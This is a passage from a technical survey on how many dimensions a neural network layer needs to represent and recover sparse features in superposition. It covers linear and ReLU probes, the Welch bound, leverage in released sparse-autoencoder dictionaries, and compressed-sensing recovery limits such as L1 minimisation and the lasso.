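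At a tolerance of 1/2, the theorem covers up to 36 active features out of a million. For 100 active features, it would require more than 20 million features in total. A cruder argument, which uses a lower bound on average interference, avoids this restriction and shows that the conclusion about 4,096 dimensions still holds.

### The floor on average interference

Suppose that each probe has the right scale, so that all the diagonal entries of M are 1. The trace of M, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, is then n. For any matrix of rank at most d, the square of the trace is at most d times the sum of all the squared entries. If S is the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries, then

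n² ≤ d(n + S), so S ≥ n(n − d)/d.

Dividing by the n(n − 1) off-diagonal entries gives a lower bound on the mean squared interference between two features:

(n − d)/(d(n − 1)).

This is the Welch floor, named after Lloyd Welch, who published bounds of this kind for signal design in 1974. *Frame Moments and Welch Bound with Erasures* (2018) states it as a bound on the root-mean-square correlation among unit vectors. When n is much larger than d, the floor is close to 1/√d. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap is at least 0.0156 for any choice of dictionary and probes.

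Shrinking every probe tenfold shrinks the interference tenfold, but it shrinks the signal by the same factor. Shi and colleagues show that if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the directions are spread as evenly as possible, the linear readout with the lowest squared error multiplies each inner product by d/n. In the example, it would report a feature of value 1 as about 0.004. This cuts the squared error by a factor of n/d, here 244, compared with a correctly scaled probe, but only because the interference is so large that readings near zero have less error.

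The floor gives a lower bound on width in the worst case as well. Divide each row of M by its diagonal entry, which is more than 1 − ε. The absolute values of any k off-diagonal entries in a row must now sum to less than η = ε/(1 − ε), because some input activates exactly those k features with the signs that make their contributions add up. When n is above k², a row can then have squared entries summing to at most (n − 1)η²/k², as when every entry equals η/k. But the floor puts the average row's sum at (n − d)/d or more. Together these give

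d ≥ n/(1 + (n − 1)η²/k²).

At ε = 1/2 we have η = 1, and the lower bound for 100 active features is about 9,900 dimensions. This is only about half of the published 20,000, but it still shows that a layer of 4,096 dimensions is too narrow to guarantee linear readout within 1/2. With 20 active features, the lower bound is 400. The smallest sufficient width is then between 400 and the 8,181 dimensions of the polynomial dictionary, so these results don't determine whether 4,096 is enough.

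### Adding a cut-off

Many features are either on or off, so their probes don't need to return accurate values. Each probe only needs to exceed a cut-off when its feature is on and stay at or below it otherwise. Garg and colleagues prove that meeting this weaker requirement for every set of up to k features still takes a width of order (k²/log k) log(n/k). Adding a bias and an increasing activation function to the probe doesn't reduce the required width, since neither changes the ranking of the readings.

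Their theorem is stated for k below √n, but the proof applies Alon's bound to blocks of n/(4k + 1) features, which requires k²(4k + 1) < n. For a million features, the proof therefore covers up to 62 active features, not the 999 that the theorem states. The argument from the Welch floor again covers 100 active features and gives about 9,600 dimensions.

A cut-off does save a constant factor. In the 3,721-neuron polynomial matrix from group testing, 20 active features together share at most 60 of any other feature's 61 neurons. If the neurons add their inputs and each probe averages over its feature's neurons, the probe gives at least 1 when its feature is active and at most 60/61 when it is inactive. With a layer of 4,096 dimensions, probes can therefore correctly identify whether each of a million features is active, on every input with up to 20 active features. The margin of 1/61 leaves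 little room for noise, and it depends on every active feature having the value 1.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* tests this kind of recovery on small dictionaries. For each feature, a linear program gives the exact number of active features at which no cut-off on a linear probe still works. In random dictionaries with twice as many features as dimensions, the limit for the worst feature rises from about 3.1 at 50 dimensions to 8.9 at 400. This is very close to √d growth, as expected if d must grow with k². Small networks trained with a fourth-power loss do somewhat better, reaching 10.5 at 400 dimensions, but their advantage over random dictionaries shrinks from 42% to 18% over the same range.

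### How far the likeness to group testing goes

When n is large compared with k, the bounds have the same form as those for k-disjunct matrices, including the gap of order log k between the lower bound and random constructions. The polynomial matrices also work in both settings.

Superposition also stops being worthwhile at about the same point. With a million features and 1,000 active, a disjunct matrix needs a million neurons, one per feature. For linear probes at a tolerance of 1/2, the Welch bound implies a minimum of half a million dimensions, so superposition could at best halve the width.

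With OR, the k² applies to every decoder, but with addition it comes from the restriction to linear probes. A better decoder may therefore still recover the features from a layer where linear probes fail.

Dropping the worst-case guarantee removes the k² from both problems. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers one fixed set of k active features and a dictionary of random unit columns. The interference then partly cancels, and without noise a width of

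(2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

keeps all n readings within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In the example, with ε = 1/2 and δ = 1%, this is about 3,060 dimensions, compared with 88,000 for random columns that must work on every input. A random dictionary of that width fails on at most 1% of the sets of 20 features, on average. In simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, Vompa found that treating the interference as Gaussian predicts the failure rate closely when failures are rare.

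Vompa's guarantee requires the feature values to be independent of the dictionary. In a real network, training breaks that independence. The network's most common inputs could be among the 1% that fail, or training could have arranged the directions so that these inputs don't fail.

### Feature capacity

The Welch floor limits the total interference, and another measure describes how a dictionary divides it among the features. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

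Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes j = i. A feature orthogonal to all others has capacity 1. Each member of an antipodal pair has 1/2, and each of three directions at 120 degrees in a plane has 2/3. Elhage and colleagues had called the same quantity a feature's dimensionality.

The capacities in a layer of width d add up to at most d. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, Cᵢ is the squared correlation between xᵢ and the reading wᵢ·h, which is the share of the feature's variance that this reading can explain. Linear readouts can explain at most d/n of the variance on average across n features, which gives a total capacity of at most d. A million features in 4,096 dimensions therefore have an average capacity of at most 0.0041.

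Scherlis and colleagues treat capacity as a budget of d units divided among the features. If a network's loss falls as any feature gains capacity, training should divide the budget so that a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature with a partial share. A feature gets a whole dimension if extra capacity would still reduce the loss by more than that at full capacity, and gets none if it would reduce the loss by less even at zero capacity. Scherlis and colleagues solve this exactly for a toy model with quadratic neurons and independent features. In that model, sharing depends on the features' kurtosis, which for features with mean zero is the mean fourth power divided by the squared variance. At a kurtosis of 3 or less, no features share dimensions.

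Rare features have very high kurtosis. A feature that is active on one input in 50,000, with values spread uniformly around zero when active, has a kurtosis of 90,000. In this toy model, such features share dimensions over a range of importance whose highest value is about 45,000 times its lowest. This agrees with Elhage and colleagues' finding that sparsity leads to superposition, though Scherlis and colleagues' formula applies only to their loss.

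Feature capacity differs from Shannon's channel capacity because its definition involves no noise, messages or receiver. Two dictionaries with identical feature capacities can differ greatly in how well a decoder can recover their features. If two features share each of d orthogonal directions, every feature has capacity 1/2 and the total is d, the maximum, but no decoder can tell the two features in a pair apart. Flipping the sign of one feature's vector in each pair leaves the capacities unchanged, but a ReLU readout can then recover rare nonnegative features almost perfectly.

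### Leverage in released dictionaries

Capacity as defined above assumes that each feature's probe is its own direction. Scherlis and colleagues also give a version that allows for the best probe, and it equals a quantity that statisticians call leverage:

ℓᵢ = wᵢᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹wᵢ.

A feature has high leverage when the other features' directions overlap little with its own. The leverages of all n features sum to d when their directions span the whole d-dimensional space.

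*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* links leverage to the Welch floor. Among all probes that read feature i at the right scale, the least possible sum of squared interference from the other features is 1/ℓᵢ − 1. Adding this up over the features and dividing by the total that the floor requires gives the ratio

R = d/(n(n − d)) × (Σ 1/ℓᵢ − n).

The leverages have a fixed sum, so Σ 1/ℓᵢ is smallest when they all equal d/n, which makes R exactly 1. Any excess over 1 is due entirely to uneven leverage.

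Random directions have nearly equal leverage, so they should be close to the floor without any training. The study confirmed this with seven random Gaussian dictionaries, whose ratios lay between 1.0000 and 1.0005. Closeness to the floor is therefore not evidence that training finds efficient arrangements, although some researchers had treated it as a sign of this. The dictionary that assigns each direction to two features is exactly on the floor, even though it cannot be used to tell those two features apart.

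Trained dictionaries are further away. The study measured 24 released SAE dictionaries and 16 released output matrices from the feed-forward blocks of a language model. They had between 4.5 and 85 times as many columns as dimensions. All 40 were above a random matrix of the same shape, with ratios from 1.0055 to 1.2018.

Fitting an SAE might cause this unevenness by itself, whatever the data. Two SAE suites released by EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, make it possible to check. One suite was trained on the small language model SmolLM2-135M and the other on a copy with random weights, using the same method, data and ten layers. The ratios were between 1.0038 and 1.0065 on the random copy, while the lowest on the trained model was 1.0105. The excess therefore seems to come from what the model has learned, though this comparison covers only one pair of models.

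The excess has little effect on linear readout. A ratio of 1.2 means 20% more mean squared interference than the floor, which is roughly what a random dictionary would have with 17% fewer dimensions. The ratio also depends more on the layer than on the size of the dictionary. In the model Qwen3-8B, it was 1.2018 at layer 17 and 1.0178 at the last layer. At one layer of another model, Pythia-160m, it stayed at about 1.07 as the dictionary grew sixteenfold.

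The difference looks larger in the worst case. For a feature with low enough leverage, a formula gives a number of active features at which no linear probe with a cut-off can read that feature on every input. Each of the 40 matrices reached this point for some feature with 4 to 40 fewer active features than its random counterpart did. The study emphasizes that this result covers worst cases over feature values, so it rules out a guarantee without showing that probes fail in ordinary use. The result also concerns only the worst feature in each dictionary. Because the measurement uses only the matrix, that feature could be one the SAE never activates.

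A related weakness of the ratio R is that it weights every pair of features equally. Interference between two features matters only when both are active or when one is active and a probe is reading the other. A trained dictionary with a ratio of 1.2 could cause less error on real text than a random one with a ratio of 1.0 if its most overlapping pairs rarely meet either condition. Checking this would require activations as well as the matrix.

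## Reading features with a single threshold or ReLU layer

The readout in Elhage and colleagues' toy model, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), has the same form as the first step of a basic SAE, which uses learned probes in place of the columns of W. When features are either on or off, this readout amounts to comparing each reading wᵢ·h with a cut-off θ (a bias of −θ) and calling the feature active if the reading is higher. For this rule to be right on every input, the layer's width must grow roughly as k², but a width of order k log n is enough on typical inputs.

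### The size of the interference

Suppose the entries of W are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance 1/d, which makes every column's length close to 1. Let k features be active, each with the value 1. An inactive feature's reading is then the sum of its inner products with the k active columns. These inner products are uncorrelated, each with mean zero and variance 1/d, so the reading has variance k/d. The typical size of the interference is therefore √(k/d). With 20 active features, this is 0.07 in 4,096 dimensions and 0.22 in 400.

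An active feature reads about 1, so either width is enough to get most readings right. With a million features, 400 dimensions and a cut-off of 1/2, almost 99% of readings are correct, but about 13,000 inactive features are read as active, compared with only 20 that really are. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the fraction of wrong outputs goes to zero whenever d/k grows without limit, no matter how many features there are. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a layer identifies the active features correctly.

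### The exact law of the readings

Li and colleagues also give the joint distribution of all n readings. Write H for |h|²/k, which is close to 1, and let σ = √(kH/d). Then

- each active feature i reads H + σ(Zᵢ − Z̄), and
- each inactive feature j reads σYⱼ,

where the Zᵢ and Yⱼ are independent standard Gaussian numbers, also independent of H, and Z̄ is the average of the k numbers Zᵢ.

We can derive this by holding h fixed. The inactive columns were not used to form h, so they are still independent Gaussian vectors, and their inner products with h have variance |h|²/d = σ². The k active columns sum to h, so each equals h/k plus a random remainder, and the remainders sum to zero. The h/k part contributes |h|²/k = H to every active reading. The remainders contribute noise that sums to zero over the active features, which is why Z̄ appears.

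This is the noiseless case of lemmas that Barron and Joseph proved for sparse superposition codes. The receiver for those codes computes the same inner products, and iterative decoders start from this step. The law also makes it possible to simulate dictionaries too large to build, because whether a cut-off works depends only on the k active readings and the largest inactive one. Li and colleagues ran such simulations with about a trillion features.

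### How wide the layer must be

A common cut-off reads every feature correctly if it lies between the largest inactive reading and the smallest active one. The largest of N independent standard Gaussian numbers is close to √(2 ln N) when N is large. The largest inactive reading is therefore about σ√(2 ln(n − k)), and the smallest active one is about 1 − σ√(2 ln k). There is room for a cut-off between them if the width exceeds

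d ≈ 2k(√(ln k) + √(ln(n − k)))².

Li and colleagues prove that this threshold is sharp in the limit of large k and n/k. The probability of reading every feature correctly tends to 1 at any fixed percentage above the threshold, while the probes wᵢ fail at any fixed percentage below it, whatever the common cut-off. Choosing each feature's probe and cut-off from its own column doesn't help below the threshold, since the expected number of errors still grows without limit.

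For a million features with 20 active, the formula gives about 1,190 dimensions. It also matches the figure Li and colleagues state for recovery when they compare recovering features with computing logical functions of them. They take n = k⁴, so √(ln n) is twice √(ln k), and the formula becomes 2k × 9 ln k = 18k ln k.

In their simulations with 1,024 active features and n = 1,024⁴, recovery started to succeed near 106,000 dimensions, below the formula's figure of about 128,000. At 164,032 dimensions, it succeeded on 4,056 of 4,096 random draws.

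The formula is too high here because √(2 ln N) overestimates the largest of N Gaussian numbers. For a million numbers it gives 5.26, while the level that one of them exceeds on average is 4.75. Using such levels for both groups lowers the shared example to about 820 dimensions, but this is only the lower part of a gradual transition. Calculating the error rates from the exact law gives:

| Width | Inputs with every feature read correctly |
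|---|---|
| 820 | about 1 in 8 |
| 1,190 | about 4 in 5 |
| slightly over 1,700 | 99% |

These figures assume a well-chosen cut-off. Far more features are inactive than active, so false positives are the greater risk and the best cut-off is above 1/2. At 1,190 dimensions it is about 0.68. A cut-off of 1/2 needs a width of about 8k ln(n − k), or 2,210 dimensions. Vompa's guarantee that every reading is within 1/2 of its true value on 99% of inputs requires 3,060 dimensions, and the formula for that width has the same leading term.

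### Guarantees for a given dictionary

The exact law holds only for Gaussian columns. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a guarantee that covers any dictionary, provided that its columns overlap little and cover the space evenly. A dictionary of unit columns is a tight frame if WWᵀ equals n/d times the identity matrix, which means that no direction in the space gets more than its share of the columns. Suppose that each feature is active independently with probability k/n, and let μ be the coherence. For such a frame, the ReLU readout finds the correct support with probability at least 1 − ε if

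k ≤ d × (1/(8 ln(2n/ε)) − μ/6).

When μ is much smaller than 1/log n, this allows on the order of d/log n active features. Each feature's bias is minus half its squared length, minus its expected interference. The proof uses Bernstein's inequality, which bounds a sum of independent terms using their total variance and the size of the largest possible term. The variance accounts for the logarithm in d/log n, and the largest term accounts for the condition on μ.

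This generality requires many dimensions at realistic sizes. In the shared example with ε = 1%, a dictionary with the lowest coherence that the Welch bound allows would need about 4,800. Some pairs of random columns overlap much more, so the condition requires about 40,000 dimensions for a random dictionary, although about 1,700 are enough in practice. A dictionary that fails the condition may therefore still work well. The advantage of the condition is that anyone with the matrix can check it.

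### Every input instead of most inputs

Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact test for worst-case recovery. For each feature, the test adds the k largest positive inner products with the other features to the absolute values of the k − 1 most negative ones. Some choice of biases recovers every support of up to k features if and only if, for every feature, this sum is less than the feature's squared length.

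The test compares two extreme inputs. When feature i is inactive, k other active features can raise its reading to the sum of the k largest positive overlaps. When feature i is active, k − 1 others can lower its reading by the combined size of the k − 1 most negative overlaps. A cut-off exists exactly when the lowest active reading is higher than the highest inactive reading.

For Gaussian dictionaries, the largest k that passes is between order √(d/log n) and order √d. The lower limit includes a logarithm because it allows for the worst choice of columns from a large dictionary. Among n random columns, the k that overlap most with a given column have inner products of about √(2 ln(n/k)/d) with it, well above the typical 1/√d.

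An equiangular tight frame avoids these unusually large overlaps. It is a tight frame of unit vectors in which every pair has the same absolute inner product, μ. This is the lowest coherence possible, about 1/√d when n is much larger than d. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that when n > d + 1, such a frame recovers every support of up to k = ⌊⌈1/μ⌉/2⌋ features. This limit is of order √d, with no logarithmic factor. The factor of one half arises because nearly every vector in the frame has many positive and many negative overlaps, and recovery must tolerate both.

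One of their examples has 50 vectors in 25 dimensions, with μ = 1/7. The theorem guarantees recovery of any three active features. They also plot an input with six active features on the same frame, where a cut-off of 6/7 separates the readings of the active features from the rest, although some sets of four cannot be recovered with any choice of biases.

The difference is much larger for a million features in 4,096 dimensions. With random columns, the formula for typical inputs allows about 62 active features. A union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities over all combinations of columns, guarantees recovery of every support only up to six active features. With 20 active features, fewer than one random input in a hundred million is misread, but someone who knows the dictionary can construct inputs that fail.

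Better-designed dictionaries raise the number of active features that can be read correctly in the worst case. The polynomial matrix with 3,721 neurons handles any 20 active features. An equiangular tight frame of the same shape would handle any 32, but none exists, because 1/μ for such a frame must be an odd whole number unless n is d + 1 or 2d, and here it would be 64.13.

### Three directions in a plane

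The red, green and blue directions in the earlier colour example, at 120 degrees to each other, form the smallest interesting equiangular tight frame, with inner products of −1/2. With a bias of zero, the ReLU readout behaves as follows:

| Feature values | Readings before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
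| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The layer recovers a single active feature exactly, at any strength. With two features active at equal strength, it recovers the correct support but halves their values.

The readout fails in the last two rows for different reasons. When all three features are active at equal strength, their directions cancel and h is zero, as it is when none are active, so no decoder can distinguish these two inputs. With values 1 and 0.4, the readout misses the weaker feature because the stronger one pushes its reading below zero. Here h still contains the missing information, because only one combination of at most two nonnegative features produces it. A decoder that searches for that combination recovers both values.

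### Graded values, frequencies and other content

Ivanitskiy and colleagues restrict features to 0 and 1 to exclude small nonzero values. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* shows why a restriction of this kind is necessary in the worst case. If active values can be arbitrarily close to zero, active inputs can be arbitrarily close to inactive ones, and no threshold separates them with a margin. If active values lie between α and 1, the guarantee depends only on α, not on how often each value occurs.

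On typical inputs, the sum of the squared values matters too. The exact law for inactive features still holds with graded values, so their readings have a standard deviation of |h|/√d. If a feature has value 0.2 in 4,096 dimensions and 20 others have value 1, a cut-off low enough to detect the weak feature half of the time also lets through about 2,100 inactive features. A very strong feature causes errors by increasing the interference. If one of the 20 has value 10 instead, the standard deviation rises from 0.07 to 0.17, and about 600 inactive features exceed a cut-off of 0.55, which almost never failed when all 20 had value 1. A fixed bias cannot adjust to this change in interference. Dividing h by its length before reading it would keep the standard deviation constant, but would also shrink the readings of ordinary features whenever a strong one is present.

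Frequencies affect where the cut-off should be. For a feature active on a fraction p of inputs, the cut-off that minimises errors is roughly

θ = 1/2 + (k/d) ln((1 − p)/p).

At 1,190 dimensions, this gives 0.68 for a feature active on 1 in 50,000 inputs and 0.57 for a feature active on 1 in 50. Unequal frequencies also change the learned dictionary. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite toy-model experiments in which only the columns of the more frequent features came to resemble an equiangular tight frame.

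Activation vectors may also contain material that the dictionary doesn't describe. Li and colleagues extend their law to cover this by adding a Gaussian vector of squared length v², independent of the dictionary and the active features. The factor k in front of the width formula becomes k + v², and the logarithms don't change. If the extra material has the same squared length as the 20 active features together, the required width doubles from 1,190 to about 2,370. The best cut-off also rises, so one chosen without accounting for the extra material is too low.

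### Dictionaries that are not random

Training can produce overlaps much larger than those between random columns. If the directions for "cat" and "dog" have an inner product of 0.6, every input about cats gives "dog" a reading of about 0.6, which exceeds a cut-off of 0.55. A separate probe for "dog" can remove this systematic error, but it increases interference from unrelated features by 25%, because the shortest vector that has an inner product of 1 with "dog" and 0 with "cat" has length 1/√(1 − 0.36) = 1.25.

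Unequal column lengths are harder to repair. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, the small networks that beat random dictionaries in the worst case used a fourth-power loss. Networks of the same sizes trained with squared error typically had a feature that no linear probe with a cut-off could read on every input with up to two active features. This happened because some columns were much shorter than others, so combinations of the other features could imitate the short ones.

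This result is relevant because toy models and SAEs are also usually trained with squared error. But it concerns the worst feature on the worst input in small networks, and many SAEs force their dictionary columns to have equal length, which removes this particular cause. We don't yet know how well recovery typically works with a learned dictionary, and Li and colleagues list reliability for correlated and learned dictionaries among their unsolved problems.

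### An SAE with the true dictionary

Suppose an SAE's dictionary is exactly right, its probes are the dictionary columns, and the features are on or off. With d = 4,096 dimensions, a million random features and k = 20 active, the theory predicts that the SAE will almost never get the support wrong. The values will be less accurate, with errors of about √(k/d) = 0.07 each. If the SAE keeps every reading above the cut-off unchanged, the squared error of its reconstruction is about k/d, or 0.5%, of the squared length of h.

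A plain ReLU does worse because it subtracts the cut-off from each reading. With a cut-off of θ = 0.55, an active feature comes out at about 0.45, and scaling this back up to 1 also magnifies the noise. The reconstruction error rises about fivefold, to 2.5%, even though the SAE has the right dictionary and finds the right features.

An experimenter can test the prediction about supports on synthetic data by drawing a random dictionary, generating activation vectors from it, and building an SAE whose probes are the true columns. With 20 active features out of a million, the share of inputs read without error should rise from about one in eight at 820 dimensions to 99% at slightly more than 1,700. If an SAE trained on the same data does worse, its training is at fault, because a single layer with the true columns can do better.

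Li and colleagues propose a related test for small trained networks whose features are known. The tester fits a read direction for each feature and one cut-off shared by all features, then checks whether the largest and smallest readings predict which inputs fail. They also recommend recording, for each input, how far the nearest reading is from the cut-off, because this distance is informative even when a sample contains no errors.

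Nobody knows a language model's true features, but the interference can still be measured. The readings of random unit vectors chosen independently of an activation vector h have a standard deviation of |h|/√d. If the dictionary columns of apparently inactive features have a wider spread of readings, either their overlaps with the active features are not random or the SAE has missed some active features. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could add a known amount of one feature's direction to h and record whether the SAE detects it. With random overlaps, the SAE should detect the feature half the time when the amount equals the cut-off, and the detection rate should rise from near zero to near one over a few multiples of |h|/√d. A feature whose detection rate rises more gradually has more interference than a random dictionary would give it.

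## Compressed sensing and the limits of sparse recovery

When three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, a ReLU readout misses a feature of value 0.4 when another has value 1, although h determines both values. Compressed sensing is the theory of recovering such sparse vectors from few linear measurements. Its decoders solve an optimisation problem for each input instead of applying one fixed map. The best known decoder, L1 minimisation or basis pursuit, picks the vector x′ with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those satisfying Wx′ = h. This is a linear program, which standard software solves in polynomial time.

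In the example the three directions sum to zero, so adding the same number t to all three values leaves h unchanged. The candidates are therefore (1 + t, 0.4 + t, t). If features cannot be negative, the sum is smallest at t = 0, which gives the correct vector. If features can be negative, the sum of absolute values is smallest at t = −0.4, where it equals 1, so L1 minimisation returns the wrong vector, (0.6, 0, −0.4). Minimising the sum of squares gives (0.53, −0.07, −0.47), which has no zero entries.

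### Why L1 finds sparse solutions

L1 minimisation can be pictured using the smallest convex shape that contains every feature direction and its negative as points. If this shape grows from the origin until its surface reaches h, the corners of the face that touches h are the features that L1 minimisation uses. In d dimensions, a face normally has at most d corners, so at most d of the n values are nonzero, and far fewer if h lies on an edge or another small face. Minimising the sum of squares corresponds to growing a smooth ellipsoid, which has no corners and so does not favour solutions with few features.

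In the plane, the three directions and their negatives form a hexagon. The corners w₁ and w₂ are not neighbours, so the line between them runs through the interior. As the hexagon expands, its boundary reaches h on the edge from w₁ to −w₃, so L1 minimisation represents h with those two directions instead of w₁ and w₂. If features cannot be negative, the shape is a triangle with an edge from w₁ to w₂, and L1 minimisation succeeds.

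The same criterion works in any number of dimensions. The vectors whose entries have absolute values summing to at most 1 form a polytope in n dimensions, and each set of active features, with its signs, corresponds to a face. The dictionary W projects this polytope to d dimensions, and some faces end up in the interior of the projected polytope. *Living on the edge* (2013) credits David Donoho with the result that L1 minimisation succeeds if and only if the corresponding face is still a face after the projection.

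### Why the width grows with k and not k²

The usual guarantee for every input relies on the restricted isometry property. A dictionary has this property for sets of s columns, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)|x|² ≤ |Wx|² ≤ (1 + δ)|x|²

for every x with at most s nonzero values. Take s = 2k. The difference between two vectors with k active features has at most 2k nonzero values, so if δ is below 1, no two such vectors give the same h. If δ is small enough, L1 minimisation also recovers every one of them.

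Random dictionaries have the property at a modest width d. For any one set of s columns, the chance of a violation is at most about e^(−cδ²d) for some constant c, once d is a large enough multiple of s. There are at most (en/s)ˢ such sets, so the chances add up to less than one when d exceeds a constant times s log(n/s). For s = 2k, this width is of order k log(n/k). Garg and colleagues contrast this classical theorem with their bound for linear probes, which grows roughly as k².

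The difference arises because a linear probe works only if every reading is accurate, even when all the overlaps add up. L1 minimisation fits all the active features jointly, so it requires only that the lengths of sparse combinations be nearly preserved. For a typical set of k random columns, the relative error in squared length is at most about 2√(k/d), which is small when d is a large multiple of k.

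Without noise, even fewer dimensions are enough to determine the vector. Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, note that 2k + 1 random measurements determine every vector with k nonzero values. For 20 active features, 41 dimensions are enough, but the known general method of finding the vector is to search through sets of columns.

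### The Donoho–Tanner transition

Donoho and Tanner calculated how many faces survive a random Gaussian projection. When n is much larger than d, and both k and n are large, L1 minimisation recovers a typical support if

d > 2k ln(n/d)

and fails below this width. The width appears on both sides, so we solve the formula by trial. For a million features with 20 active, it gives about 322 dimensions. A single threshold layer has no chance at this width, because the largest inactive reading is about 1.2, while an active feature of value 1 reads about 1. L1 minimisation also recovers graded values exactly, however small they are, as long as there is no noise.

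The 322 dimensions are slightly fewer than the 338 bits needed to specify the support. This is possible because a noiseless real number can carry more than one bit.

To recover every support and not just typical ones, Donoho and Tanner's formula is

d > 2e k ln(n/(d√π)),

or about 724 dimensions in the example. This is a slight underestimate, since the formula approaches the true threshold slowly. For a random dictionary, the guarantee for every input therefore costs L1 minimisation a factor of little more than two. For the threshold layer it changes the growth from k to k².

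Knowing that features are nonnegative helps most when n is only a few times d. With twice as many features as dimensions, L1 minimisation recovers a typical support of up to 0.38d features, or 0.56d if they are known to be nonnegative. For n much larger than d, the two limits approach the same formula.

### Noise hides the weakest features first

If h also contains noise, the equation Wx′ = h is no longer the right constraint. The lasso instead minimises

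|h − Wx′|² + λ Σ|x′ᵢ|,

where λ sets the price of using features. If the columns are orthogonal, the lasso subtracts λ/2 from each reading and sets anything smaller to zero. A price high enough to keep out false features that merely fit the noise therefore also removes real features of the same size.

Weak features are a problem for any decoder. Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal (2008), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery*, describe the difficulty with two ratios. SNR is the squared length of the signal divided by that of the noise. MAR, the minimum-to-average ratio, is the square of the smallest active value divided by the mean square of the active values. For large k, even an exhaustive search that is given k, but not the values, fails to find the exact support when

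d < 2k ln(n − k)/(MAR × SNR) + k − 1.

This condition compares the weakest active feature with the noise. If the noise has length v, its inner product with a unit column has a standard deviation of v/√d. The largest of n − k such products is about v√(2 ln(n − k)/d). If an active feature is weaker than this, the decoder is likely to choose an inactive column that happens to fit the noise better.

Suppose the SNR is 10 and there are 20 features of equal strength. The bound is then 74 dimensions. If one feature has value 0.2 and the other 19 have value 1, the bound rises to about 1,330, although those 19 may be easy to find at a much smaller width. At 4,096 dimensions, with the same amount of noise, the search starts to miss features with values below about 0.12.

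As Fletcher and colleagues report, Martin Wainwright found that when noise is faint and MAR stays away from zero, the lasso recovers the support at a width of about

d = 2k ln(n − k) + k + 1,

which is 574 dimensions in the example. MAR doesn't appear in this formula. It does appear in the guarantee for the simplest decoder, which takes the k columns with the largest absolute inner products with h. That decoder needs 8k ln(n − k)/MAR dimensions even when noise is negligible. With equal values this is 2,210, the same as for a threshold layer with a cut-off of 1/2. With one feature at 0.2 it is about 52,600, because the interference from the strong features hides the weak one. Fitting all features jointly removes that interference, so per-input optimisation has its largest advantage on inputs with both strong and weak features.

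### All or nothing

When all active features have the same value, recovery can fail for all of them at once. Reeves, Xu and Zadik (2019), in *The All-or-Nothing Phenomenon in Sparse Linear Regression*, study on/off features, a random Gaussian dictionary and Gaussian noise. They find a critical width of

d* = 2k ln(n/k)/ln(1 + SNR).

An exhaustive search recovers almost the entire support at any fixed percentage above d*, but no decoder recovers even a small fixed fraction of it at any fixed percentage below d*. The theorem's impossibility result requires k to be smaller than √n by a factor of some power of n, and both results require the SNR to be above a large enough constant.

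The formula is the information in the support divided by the capacity of one dimension. At an SNR of 10, a dimension carries at most ½ log₂(11) = 1.73 bits, and naming 20 features out of a million takes 338 bits, so the critical width is about 195. (The formula itself gives 180, because it approximates the number of supports.)

At 150 dimensions, the decoder has received up to three quarters of the bits but recovers nothing. Reeves and colleagues explain this by adding dimensions one at a time. A new dimension supplies its full 1.73 bits only if the decoder can't predict any of it from the earlier ones. If the decoder had already identified part of the support, it could predict part of the new measurement, which would then add less information. Recovery at d* requires nearly the full amount from every dimension, so the best estimate must be almost useless until just before d*.

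*It was "all" for "nothing"* (2021) lists the same behaviour in group testing and several other problems where k is much smaller than n. With only 20 active features, the change is gradual. The step also depends on the features having equal strength, since strong features can become recoverable at a smaller width than weak ones. *Generalized Approximate Message-Passing for Compressed Sensing with Sublinear Sparsity* (Takeuchi, 2024) proves that a similar step occurs for a fast iterative decoder when active values stay away from zero.

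### The gap between possible and fast

Less noise reduces the minimum width at which recovery is possible, but barely helps known fast decoders. At an SNR of 1,000, this critical width falls from 195 to 68 dimensions, while L1 minimisation needs 322 even without noise. No known polynomial-time method closes this gap for random dictionaries and features of equal strength. Fast decoders can work at widths inside the gap if a designer can choose the feature strengths or the structure of the dictionary, as the builders of sparse regression codes do.

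The evidence that the gap is real is mostly proofs that particular kinds of algorithm fail. Gamarnik and Zadik (2017), in *Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression. Algorithmic Barriers and a Local Search Algorithm*, show that for on/off features the lasso, with a wide range of penalties, fails when there are fewer than some small constant times k log n measurements. In the same range, the supports that fit h almost equally well fall into two groups, one that overlaps heavily with the true support and one that hardly overlaps with it at all. Supports with intermediate overlap fit worse, and a search that changes a few features at a time would have to pass through them to get from the second group to the first. Above a larger constant times k log n, this separation disappears and a simple local search succeeds.

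Other evidence comes from low-degree polynomials. The task here is easier than recovery: decide whether h is a noisy sum of k columns or has nothing to do with the dictionary. A test computes a polynomial in the entries of W and h and checks whether its value differs between the two cases. *The Franz-Parisi Criterion and Computational Trade-offs in High Dimensional Statistics* (2022) writes k = n^θ and d = Rk ln(n/k), and proves that for low noise and θ below 1/4, every polynomial of degree much smaller than k fails if

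R < 2(1 − √θ)/(1 + √θ).

Above this limit, there is a fast test that counts the columns whose inner product with h exceeds a chosen level. As θ approaches zero, the limit approaches R = 2, where fast recovery starts, so the evidence then covers the whole gap. But in the shared example, θ is 0.22 and the limit is R = 0.73, or about 158 dimensions, so the evidence doesn't cover recovery between 158 and 322 dimensions.

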